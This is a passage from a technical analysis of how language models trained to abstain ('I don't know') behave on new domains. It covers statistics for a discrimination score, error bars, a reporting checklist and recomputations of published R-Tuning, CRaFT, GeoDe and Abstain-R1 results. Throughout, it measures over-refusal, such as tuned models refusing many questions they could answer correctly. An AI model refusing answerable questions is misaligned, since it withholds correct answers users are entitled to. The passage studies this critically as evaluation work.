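A model that refuses everything has 100% generalisation and 0% specificity, and one that refuses nothing has the reverse. If a model refuses at random, the two add up to 100% whatever the refusal rate, so the amount by which they exceed 100% serves the same purpose as *J*. The next table averages the published results for the four open-weight models on which all five techniques were tried.

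| | Generalisation | Specificity | Excess over 100%, single concepts | Excess over 100%, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to refuse | 54% | 79% | 33 | 27 |
| Instruction with worked examples | 72% | 67% | 39 | 29 |
| Activation steering | 61% | 86% | 47 | 37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79% | 69% | 49 | 38 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 46% | 85% | 31 | 29 |

(Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it runs. Preference training rewards one of two candidate replies.)

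Vasisht and colleagues judge the trade-off by the gap between generalisation and specificity, and so rate fine-tuning best for single concepts and worst for combinations, where it scores 90% on generalisation and 48% on specificity. But a model that refuses half of all questions at random would score 50% on both and have no gap. If methods are instead compared by the sum of the two scores minus 100%, fine-tuning is slightly ahead of steering in both cases. On combinations, it refuses nearly all the questions it should, along with far too many others.

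Gemma-2 2B with worked examples gave the most extreme result. It refused 98% of the questions about lower-level combinations, which would rank it first among the models tested if generalisation were the only measure, but it answered only 8% of the neighbouring questions.

SELECT tests refusal by topic, regardless of what the model knows, so its figures do not estimate *J* for knowledge. Its scores also overstate how well fine-tuning generalises, because the training data included questions about the lower-level concepts. The only change the design needs for abstention training is to use neighbouring questions that the tuned model gets right when forced to answer. Specificity is then *h* on those questions. An *h* of 0.55 near the refused training material and 0.85 further away, at equal difficulty, would show that refusal had spread by topic.

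Editing questions gives even closer neighbours. Muhamed and colleagues altered questions and their supporting passages so that some became unanswerable, while the mildest edits left them answerable. GPT-4o attempted only 4.3% of the unanswerable versions but refused more than 60% of the answerable ones, so its attempt rates differed by less than 36 percentage points. These items test whether a model can detect a flawed passage, which is a different skill from detecting a gap in its own knowledge.

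### Error bars for *J*

*J* is the difference between two shares measured on separate sets of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a share and the rule for combining two of them. With *n₁* known questions and *n₀* unknown ones:

- standard error of *J* = √( *h*(1 − *h*)/*n₁* + *f*(1 − *f*)/*n₀* )

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If *h* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.3, with 500 questions of each kind, the standard error of *J* is 0.03 and its interval is about ±0.06. The interval for the difference in *J* between two such domains is about ±0.08. With 100 questions of each kind, the intervals widen to ±0.13 for *J* and ±0.19 for the difference, so a fall in *J* from 0.30 to 0.15 could be noise.

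An evaluator can use the same variances to calculate how many questions to collect. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 in *J* between two domains, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 700 known and 700 unknown questions per domain. The total of 2,800 is more than many published tests use.

A statistically insignificant difference isn't evidence that *J* is the same in both domains, since a small enough test will nearly always produce one. To claim equality, the evaluator should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 0.10, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie between −0.10 and 0.10. With 500 questions of each kind per domain, the observed difference would have to be smaller than about 0.02 to meet this requirement.

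Comparing two models takes fewer questions when both answer the same ones, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and much of the noise cancels. Miller works through a case where a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores cuts the variance of their difference by a third, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller in controlled experiments. *J* complicates the calculation, since a question may be known to one model and unknown to the other. A bootstrap handles this by drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping both models' results for each, and recomputing both values of *J* and their difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Pairing can't reduce the noise in a comparison between two domains, because their questions differ.

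All of these intervals assume independent questions. Miller shows that standard errors calculated this way can be too small when several questions share a passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. *RefusalBench* has the same structure, with 1,600 items built from 100 original questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If that applied here, an interval of ±0.06 should be between ±0.10 and ±0.15.

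The usual way to account for related answers is to resample whole groups. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, does this for questions that share a passage and for repeated samples of one question. Asking 100 questions ten times each measures performance on those 100 more precisely, but it isn't equivalent to asking 1,000 different questions.

### Too few known questions

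A very hard test set gives a poor estimate of *h* because *h* depends only on known questions, and such a set contains few of them. The next table keeps *h* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.3 in a set of 1,000 questions.

| Base accuracy | Known questions | 95% interval for *J* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | ±0.06 |
| 20% | 200 | ±0.07 |
| 10% | 100 | ±0.10 |
| 5% | 50 | ±0.14 |
| 2% | 20 | ±0.22 |

At 5% accuracy, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 known questions, so adding unknown questions would barely reduce it, however many were added. To get 500 known questions at that accuracy, the evaluator would have to write 10,000 questions in total.

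Over-refusal is also easy to miss in the headline figures for such a set. If training cuts *h* from 0.8 to 0.6, users lose a quarter of the correct answers they were getting, but overall accuracy only falls from 4% to 3%. The refusal rate rises, but on a hard set that looks like good judgment. Very easy sets have too few unknown questions to measure *f*.

The standard error formula is unreliable when *h* is near 0 or 1. A model that answers all 20 known questions has an *h* of 1 and a standard error of 0, but a model with a true *h* of 0.86 would also answer all 20 about 5% of the time. An interval designed for small counts, such as Wilson's, still shows uncertainty in this case.

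### One dataset is one observation

Adding questions from a dataset makes the estimate of *J* more precise for that dataset, but a claim that abstention transfers to new domains also covers other datasets.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the US standards agency's guide to evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider uncertainty interval, because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. The same reasoning applies to domains, because the tested domain is only one of those the evaluator could have picked.

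Suppose a tuned model has *J* values of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 in five new domains, each with 500 known and 500 unknown questions. An evaluator who tested only the first domain would correctly report 0.05 ± 0.06 for that dataset and conclude that abstention hadn't transferred, while one who tested only the last would correctly report 0.45 ± 0.06 for that dataset and conclude that it had.

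The average is 0.27, with an interval of about ±0.03 if we treat the 5,000 questions as one sample, or ±0.21 (0.06 to 0.48) if we treat the five domains as five observations. We can use only the wider interval to generalize beyond these five domains, and it describes the average over new domains, so the result for a single new domain could easily fall outside it.

Miller points out that when scores within a group of questions are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation. Scores within one dataset are less correlated than that, but the questions share the same writers, format and answer key, and whatever made the model abstain more or less often on that dataset. With only one outside dataset, nobody can separate these influences from the effect of leaving the training domain. Zhu and colleagues used one outside dataset for each question format, so they had one observation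 of transfer per format.

With several domains, a mixed-effects model can estimate the average and the spread across domains together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the version for groups of questions, which gives each group its own offset from the average. The model can estimate the spread only roughly from five domains, and not at all from one. The domains should also differ substantially, since a second exam dataset with the same format may add little information.

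Testing many domains raises the chance of a false positive. If refusals were random in ten domains, there would be a 40% chance that at least one reached significance at the 5% level. *evalci* corrects for every comparison in the test, including any an author might want to omit. Results also vary between training runs, so a claim about a training method needs evidence from more than one tuned model.

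### A reporting checklist

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything and to record each later change to the procedure. For a test of transfer, the evaluator should fix these points in advance:

- the new domains, and the gain in *J* over the prompted untuned model that will count as transfer
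- the number of known and unknown questions needed to detect that gain
- the prompts, the samples per question, the rule for calling a question known and the difficulty bins
- the treatment of hedged answers, unreadable replies and safety refusals
- the baselines, the main score and the correction for multiple tests

A companion post, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends publishing confidence intervals, human checks of automatic grading and any conflicts of interest. It also suggests holding back part of the test set so that later models can't train on it. Applied to abstention, the published results should include:

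- the four counts for every domain and difficulty bin, for the tuned model and each language-model baseline
- persistent refusals and unreadable replies, in their own columns
- *J*, coverage and base accuracy with intervals, and the number of independent groups of questions
- *h* on known questions close to the refused training material
- every domain tested, including those where the model failed
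- model versions, sampling settings, full prompts and the sources of the training data
- how often human readers agreed with the grader, and any changes made after seeing results
- the evaluator's ties to the developer

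## What published out-of-domain results show when recomputed

Few papers on abstention training publish the four counts for a new domain, but several publish enough to estimate them. None of the papers below reports *h*, *f*, *J* or d′, so those values are calculated from the published rates.

Most of these calculations count a question as known if the starting model answered it correctly. They measure how well the tuned model separates what it knows from what it doesn't only if tuning left the underlying answers unchanged, which is often false. Where a paper also tested a conventionally tuned copy, that copy's accuracy can substitute for the missing forced-answer pass. A conclusion is safer if both calculations support it.

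### R-Tuning on held-out subjects

The studies from 2023 and 2024 used models that nobody would deploy now, but their recipe is still the usual baseline. Zhang and colleagues give unusually complete figures for the replacement variant, in which the model either answers or refuses. For each test set, they report the answer rate, the untuned model's accuracy on all questions, and its accuracy on only those questions that the tuned model answered. This gives:

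- *h* = answer rate × untuned accuracy on answered questions / untuned accuracy on all questions
- *f* = answer rate × untuned error rate on answered questions / untuned error rate on all questions

After tuning, LLaMA-7B answered 441 of every 1,000 ParaRel questions on the subjects it had trained on. The untuned model got 378 of the 1,000 right, and the tuned model answered 319 of those, so *h* is 319/378, or 0.84. The untuned model got the other 622 wrong, and the tuned model answered 122 of those, so *f* is 122/622, or 0.20.

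The next table compares the training subjects with the held-out ones.

| | Refusals | *h* | *f* | *J* | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 55% → 59% | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.20 → 0.31 | 0.68 → 0.32 | 2.02 → 0.83 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 56% → 72% | 0.84 → 0.51 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.65 → 0.36 | 1.86 → 1.04 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 56% → 70% | 0.83 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.67 → 0.46 | 1.95 → 1.33 |
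| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 94% → 98% | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.06 → 0.02 | −0.01 → 0.00 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 90% → 87% | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.38 → 0.35 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 57% → 52% | 0.57 → 0.63 | 0.32 → 0.35 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.64 → 0.74 |

On the held-out ParaRel subjects, LLaMA-7B refuses 16 points more than it does in-domain, and 11 of those points are refusals of questions the untuned model could answer. If *h* and *f* had stayed at their in-domain values, the slightly lower base accuracy would have raised refusals by only about 2 points. The result still looks like a success in the usual summary, because the model refuses more and is right on 69.5% of what it answers, compared with 43.4% for a conventionally tuned model that answers everything.

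OpenLLaMA-3B loses even more discrimination, but its refusal rate hardly changes. It answers fewer of the known questions and more of the unknown ones, and the two changes nearly cancel. An evaluator who checked only the cases where refusals rose would miss this loss.

The MMLU rows are weaker evidence than you would expect from how many there are. On these four-option questions, untuned OpenLLaMA-3B is 21% accurate in-domain and 25% out of domain, so its "known" questions are probably lucky guesses that no refusal policy could have picked out. LLaMA-7B scores 27% in-domain, barely better than guessing.

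LLaMA-13B answers enough questions correctly for the test to be informative, and its *J* is about the same on the held-out subjects as in-domain. The rise from 0.25 to 0.29 has a 95% interval of about ±0.04, so it may be noise. After correcting for lucky guesses, *J* is 0.47 in-domain and 0.46 on the held-out subjects. This is the best evidence for transfer in the table, although both sets consist of exam questions in one format.

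### How much of the fall on ParaRel is real?

Conventional tuning raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on the ParaRel training subjects from 37.8% to 63.7%. A model tuned to refuse may also have learned many answers. If so, judging its refusals against the untuned model could make them look better than they are.

A second estimate uses the conventionally tuned model's accuracy in place of *a* in the formulas and takes the other values from the tuned model's own correct and wrong answers.

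| ParaRel | *J*, judged by the untuned model | *J*, using the conventional copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 0.68 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.09 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.65 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.30 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.67 → 0.46 | 0.41 → 0.43 |

OpenLLaMA-3B loses about half or more of its discrimination by either estimate. LLaMA-7B loses some. For LLaMA-13B, the drop disappears with the second reference, because the copy's advantage over the untuned model is much larger on the training subjects (25 points) than on the held-out ones (7 points).

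The true value probably lies between the two columns. The replacement variant shows the model true answers only to questions it already got right, so the model should learn fewer new facts than the copy, but it still learns ParaRel's format and kinds of answer. A forced-answer pass on the tuned model would have settled this. Without one, the safest reading is that discrimination transferred badly in the smallest model and may have transferred well in the largest.

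All these values also pool questions from many subjects. ParaRel has 31 domains, of which 16 were held out. A model that refused every question in some subjects would get part of its *J* from doing so, and Zhang and colleagues don't publish the breakdown needed to check this.

### Average precision gives a mixed picture

Zhang and colleagues report average precision for the main variant of R-Tuning, in which the model answers every question and then states whether it is sure. In-domain, this variant scores higher than conventional tuning in all six combinations of model and dataset, but by less than one point in five of them. On the held-out subjects, it scores higher in four of six.

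The next table adds two more systems from the same experiments. The first is a version of R-Tuning that needs no answer key. It samples ten answers to each training question and attaches "I am unsure" to the half of the questions on which the answers disagree most. The second is a conventionally tuned model that answers each test question ten times, takes the most common answer, and uses that answer's share of the ten as its confidence.

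| Average precision, held-out subjects | R-Tuning | R-Tuning, labels from disagreement | Conventional tuning | Conventional tuning, ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.4 | 72.0 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 74.6 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 72.1 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 80.9 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.8 | 25.5 | 26.1 | 23.1 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 68.7 | 67.7 | 66.4 | 62.8 |
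| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 77.4 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 70.1 |

On ParaRel with LLaMA-7B, ordinary fine-tuning produced the best ranking of the four, so training the model to say "I am unsure" did not improve the ranking. R-Tuning's largest win, 13 points on ParaRel with LLaMA-13B, is due in large part to a weak baseline. The conventionally tuned 13B model was about as accurate as the 7B one (42% against 43%), but its average precision was 14 points lower. R-Tuning's average precision rose by less than 3 points from 7B to 13B.

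Removing the effect of base accuracy would require R-Tuning's own accuracy on each set, which these tables don't give. The confidence score combines the probability of the model's answer with the probability of "I am sure", so a good ranking may come partly from the answer probabilities, which any language model has.

### From TriviaQA to Natural Questions

Zhu and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions, which was much harder for their models. The untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 66.8% right on TriviaQA and 40.3% on Natural Questions. They compared the basic recipe with their own refinement, CRaFT, which is meant to remove contradictory training examples. CRaFT starts with a short trial round of tuning and discards questions that the model got wrong but was getting better at. From the rest, it keeps the known questions that the model answers most consistently and the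 unknown ones that it answers least consistently.

With the basic recipe, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 41% of TriviaQA and 57% of Natural Questions, the harder dataset. The tuned model was right on 40.2% of the Natural Questions it answered, almost exactly the untuned model's score on the full set. If tuning left the answers unchanged, *J* is 0.00, with an interval of about ±0.03, and the refusals there were no better than random.

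The conventionally tuned copy, however, was right on only 30% of the Natural Questions it answered, so fine-tuning on TriviaQA seems to have made the model much less accurate outside that dataset. If the refusal-tuned model lost as much accuracy, its 40% is 10 points better than it would have done by answering everything, which means it did tend to refuse questions it would have gotten wrong.

The next table shows both estimates. The second uses the copy's accuracy on the questions it answered in place of its accuracy on all questions, because the copy also refused 7% of TriviaQA and about 30% of Natural Questions. The prompted rows show the starting models with an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate.

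| TriviaQA → Natural Questions | Refusals | *J*, judged by the starting model | *J*, using the copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 25% → 30% | 0.18 → 0.13 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, basic recipe | 41% → 57% | 0.28 → 0.00 | 0.45 → 0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B, CRaFT | 46% → 54% | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.47 → 0.23 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 41% → 41% | 0.21 → 0.16 | – |
| Llama-2-7B, basic recipe | 40% → 56% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.41 → 0.23 |
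| Llama-2-7B, CRaFT | 49% → 62% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.29 |

The fall is large whichever column we use. All four tuned models lose 0.18 to 0.31 of *J*, while the prompted models lose about 0.05. The prompted models faced the same harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the tuned models' loss. It could still explain some of it, since nobody has matched the two sets question by question.

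On Natural Questions, whether the tuned models beat the prompted ones depends on which model's accuracy serves as the reference. With the starting model's accuracy, only CRaFT on Llama-2-7B beats its prompted counterpart. With the copy's accuracy, all four tuned models beat theirs, by 0.07 to 0.13. The copy may exaggerate the forgetting because its training included correct answers to questions it didn't know, so I would treat the second column as an optimistic estimate.

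A deployer choosing between the prompted and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B can compare their counts of correct and wrong answers directly, without either estimate. On Natural Questions, the prompted model gave 31.1 correct and 38.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, while the model tuned by the basic recipe gave 17.2 correct and 25.6 wrong. Training therefore removed 13.0 errors and 13.9 correct answers. On TriviaQA, it removed 7.6 errors and 8.5 correct answers, which is nearly the same ratio. The tradeoff would still be better for users who ask TriviaQA questions, because correct answers were far more common there before tuning and a smaller share of them was lost.

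Withholding the prompted model's answers at random would have removed about 2.6 correct answers for every error removed on TriviaQA and 0.8 on Natural Questions. Training removed 1.1 on both, which is much better than random on TriviaQA but worse than random on Natural Questions.

### From MMLU to easier science questions

Zhu and colleagues also trained on MMLU and tested on ARC's science questions. Here the new domain is easier, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 66.8% right on MMLU and 80.6% on ARC. The values below again assume that tuning left the answers unchanged.

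| Llama-3-8B, MMLU → ARC | Refusals | *h* | *f* | *J* | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 33% → 20% | 0.75 → 0.81 | 0.51 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.07 | 0.6 → 0.2 |
| Basic recipe | 15% → 4% | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.65 → 0.83 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| CRaFT | 37% → 13% | 0.80 → 0.92 | 0.29 → 0.65 | 0.51 → 0.27 | 1.4 → 1.0 |

With the basic recipe, *J* halves but d′ barely changes, as we would expect if the threshold had moved. If *h* and *f* had stayed fixed, the model would have refused about 10% of ARC. It refused 4%, so it refused less readily on the easier material and, as a result, answered most of the questions it should have refused.

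That diagnosis is tentative. ARC has only 1,172 questions, of which the untuned model missed about 230, and the difference in d′ between the two sets has an interval of roughly ±0.3. The result also depends on which model's accuracy is used as the reference. Conventional tuning raised accuracy by almost 3 points on MMLU but did not change it on ARC, and with the conventionally tuned copy as the reference, *J* falls only from 0.21 to 0.17.

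CRaFT's lead on ARC also depends on a setting. The number of questions in its trial round was 1,000 in the main results, which gives the *J* of 0.27. An appendix reports the same test with 200, 500 and 1,629 questions, and those results give 0.20, 0.17 and 0.17, hardly better than the basic recipe. On Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B, by contrast, the choice made almost no difference. (The appendix also lists 66.8% correct on ARC for the basic recipe, where the main table has 79.4%. Only the main table's figure fits the published THS.)

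The assumption that tuning leaves answers unchanged fails for Llama-2-7B. The model tuned with the basic recipe answered 55.8% of ARC questions correctly even though it could refuse, while the untuned model answered 53.9% correctly without that option. Using the untuned model as the baseline would make *h* 1.04, but a share cannot exceed 1.

We can still put limits on *J*. The tuned model refused 6.1% of the questions, so its forced accuracy must lie between 55.8%, if it knew none of the refused questions, and 61.9%, if it knew all of them. *J* is then between −0.10 and 0.14. On MMLU the same model's *J* was about 0.25, judged by the starting model's answers, so some of its discrimination probably did not transfer to ARC. Limits like these need no assumption about tuning, but they are only useful when a model refuses few questions. If it refuses half, they allow almost any value of *J*.

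### Training only on clear cases

GeoDe, a more recent method from An and colleagues, tries to improve the training labels. It fits a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state) to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. Questions near the probe's dividing line are ambiguous, and in the closest tenth the probe does little better than chance, so GeoDe trains only on the 25% of questions farthest from the line.

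They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, then tested them on Natural Questions, on the science exam set SciQ, and on SimpleQA. The results come as two F1 scores, one for answering and one for abstaining. With the starting model's accuracy as *a*, and provided that no question changes between right and wrong during tuning, the two scores are:

- answering F1 = 2*a·h* / (*a* + coverage)
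- abstention F1 = 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *a*) + refusal rate)

Coverage and the refusal rate depend only on *a*, *h* and *f*, which gives two equations for the two unknowns, *h* and *f*. For R-Tuning with Llama on TriviaQA, the scores of 0.773 and 0.716 give *h* = 0.66 and *f* = 0.08. The next table gives *J* for each test set. The GeoDe columns use the version that reads the model's state just before it starts to answer.

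| | Llama: *a* | Prompted | R-Tuning | GeoDe | Qwen: *a* | Prompted | R-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training) | 66% | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 55% | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Natural Questions | 41% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 34% | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| SciQ | 73% | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 82% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

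An and colleagues conclude that GeoDe generalises well, and it does beat R-Tuning in seven of these eight comparisons. But both methods lose much of their advantage over a prompt outside TriviaQA. With Qwen, R-Tuning's advantage in *J* is 0.21 on TriviaQA and within 0.05 of zero on the three other sets. GeoDe's is 0.26 on TriviaQA and between 0.01 and 0.06 on the others.

The paper's summary score, the harmonic mean of the two F1 scores, gives the same result on Natural Questions without any conversion. With Llama, R-Tuning and the prompt tie at 58.7, and GeoDe reaches 64.0. With Qwen, R-Tuning scores a point below the prompt, and GeoDe scores about two points above it.

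Llama's result on SciQ is the clear exception. Both tuned versions score more than 0.4 above the prompted model, as they did on TriviaQA. The prompted model refused only about 3% of SciQ questions, which left little room to show discrimination, but its d′ was also close to zero. Training does seem to have carried over a skill here that the prompt couldn't elicit, but R-Tuning also refused 44% of the SciQ questions that Llama could answer.

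R-Tuning's poor result on Natural Questions is partly due to differences in threshold. With Llama, R-Tuning refused about 82% of the questions and the prompted model refused 35%, and *J* tends to be low when a model refuses that often. Measured by d′, R-Tuning's advantage over the prompted model falls from 1.2 on TriviaQA to 0.4 on Natural Questions, so perhaps a third of it remains.

Abstention F1 alone would suggest a gain. With Llama, R-Tuning's abstention F1 rises from 71.6 on TriviaQA to 96.1 on SimpleQA, where its *J* is lowest. SimpleQA is so hard for Llama that a model refusing every question would score an F1 of 96.5, higher than any method tested.

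Selecting clear training cases helps a little in the new domain, as An and colleagues intended. With Qwen on Natural Questions, training on the questions farthest from the dividing line gives a *J* of 0.28, compared with 0.21 for the nearest. A simpler filter, which keeps only questions that the model gets right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten, gives 0.25.

### Checking the conversion

An and colleagues published enough data from one other transfer test to check the assumption. They gave the tuned models questions with a passage containing the answer, and counted a question as unknown if the starting model still got it wrong. Besides F1 scores, they report the shares of correct and wrong answers, which make it possible to account for questions that switched between known and unknown.

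During R-Tuning, about 5 questions per 100 went from wrong to right and 1 went from right to wrong. The full calculation, judged by the starting model, gives a *J* of 0.27, and the shortcut used in the table above gives 0.33. For the better GeoDe version, the full calculation gives 0.43 and the shortcut 0.46. If the other test sets behaved similarly, the table's *J* values for the tuned models are slightly too high, which would further weaken the case for transfer on Natural Questions.

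The results of the passage test are encouraging. The prompted model's *J* was 0.21. R-Tuning scored slightly higher and this version of GeoDe scored 0.21 higher, although neither had trained with passages. When An and colleagues added a second, distracting passage, *J* fell to 0.18 for the prompted model, 0.23 for R-Tuning and 0.27 for GeoDe, which removed more than half of GeoDe's gain over the prompted model. In one of their examples, the distractor raised the probe's estimate that Qwen could answer a question about the origin of Latin, and the model then answered wrongly.

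The paper also reports that GeoDe beats R-Tuning on smaller Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It doesn't give those models' starting accuracies, so nobody can convert their F1 scores into *h* and *f*.

### Reinforcement learning and questions with missing information

*Abstain-R1* trained its 3-billion-parameter model first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the model earns 1 point for a right answer to an answerable question, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, it earns 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing.

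A model that doesn't know the answer to an answerable question therefore does better by guessing than by refusing. The training teaches the model to spot flawed questions but discourages it from abstaining when it lacks knowledge, so any transfer we find is transfer of the ability to spot flawed questions.

The available measure is the one used for the Minecraft benchmark, the gap between the shares of answerable and unanswerable questions attempted.

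| | Attempts, answerable | Attempts, unanswerable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Abstain-Test, close to the training data* | | | |
| Untuned | 81.2% | 90.6% | −0.09 |
| Untuned, five examples in the prompt | 76.8% | 40.8% | 0.36 |
| Worked examples only | 82.7% | 48.1% | 0.35 |
| More worked examples, no reinforcement learning | 75.9% | 21.6% | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 87.5% | 34.9% | 0.53 |
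| Abstain-R1 | 79.6% | 31.9% | 0.48 |
| *Abstain-QA, unseen* | | | |
| Untuned | 84.7% | 70.0% | 0.15 |
| Abstain-R1 | 83.2% | 59.9% | 0.23 |

On Abstain-QA, the unseen dataset, training widened the gap between attempt rates on answerable and unanswerable questions by about 0.09. Attempts at unanswerable questions fell by 10 points and attempts at answerable ones by only 1.5, so the model didn't simply refuse more of everything. The gain on Abstain-Test was much larger, at 0.57, but a prompt with five examples produced most of that gain. The paper doesn't report results for that prompt on Abstain-QA, so we can't tell how much of the 0.09 it would have produced.

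The Minecraft test described earlier did control for the prompt, and the gap also widened by about 0.09 there. Modest gains on two unfamiliar datasets are stronger evidence than a gain on only one.

The ablations in the table suggest that the full method isn't the best at choosing when to abstain, because two simpler versions have wider gaps on Abstain-Test. The full method does give better answers and explanations. It got 57% of the answerable questions right, compared with 47% for the version with more worked examples, and it correctly explained what was missing in 55% of the unanswerable cases, compared with 8.5% for reinforcement learning alone. None of the simpler versions has published results on the unseen data.

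The Abstain-QA results are not enough to determine *J* in the usual sense. Abstain-R1 answered 53.3% of the answerable questions correctly, refused 16.8% and got the rest wrong. Its *J* could be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.36, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly.

### One missing column

On SelfAware, *Abstain-R1* reports only the refusal rate on unanswerable questions, which rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. It leaves out the dataset's answerable questions, as the R-Tuning test did, so the rise could simply mean that the model refuses more questions of every kind. An and colleagues also tested three sets of unanswerable questions without reporting any answerable ones. Their R-Tuned and GeoDe versions of Llama refused 90–99% of them, but the same R-Tuned model also refused 98% of SimpleQA, where every question has an answer.

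Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report more in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, but still omit a count. They studied models that reason at length before answering. They improved abstention without retraining by monitoring the model's internal state and nudging it towards "I don't know" when the question seemed to lack information. On mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61% on the unanswerable versions, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 62% to 61%.

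The steady accuracy suggests that the model refuses few problems it could solve. But it originally got 38% of the answerable problems wrong, and the published table doesn't show how many of those it now refuses. If it refuses most of them, the method has also made the model better at recognising its own limits, not just incomplete problems. Accuracy would be the same if it refused none, so you would need the refusal rate on answerable problems to tell whether this happened.
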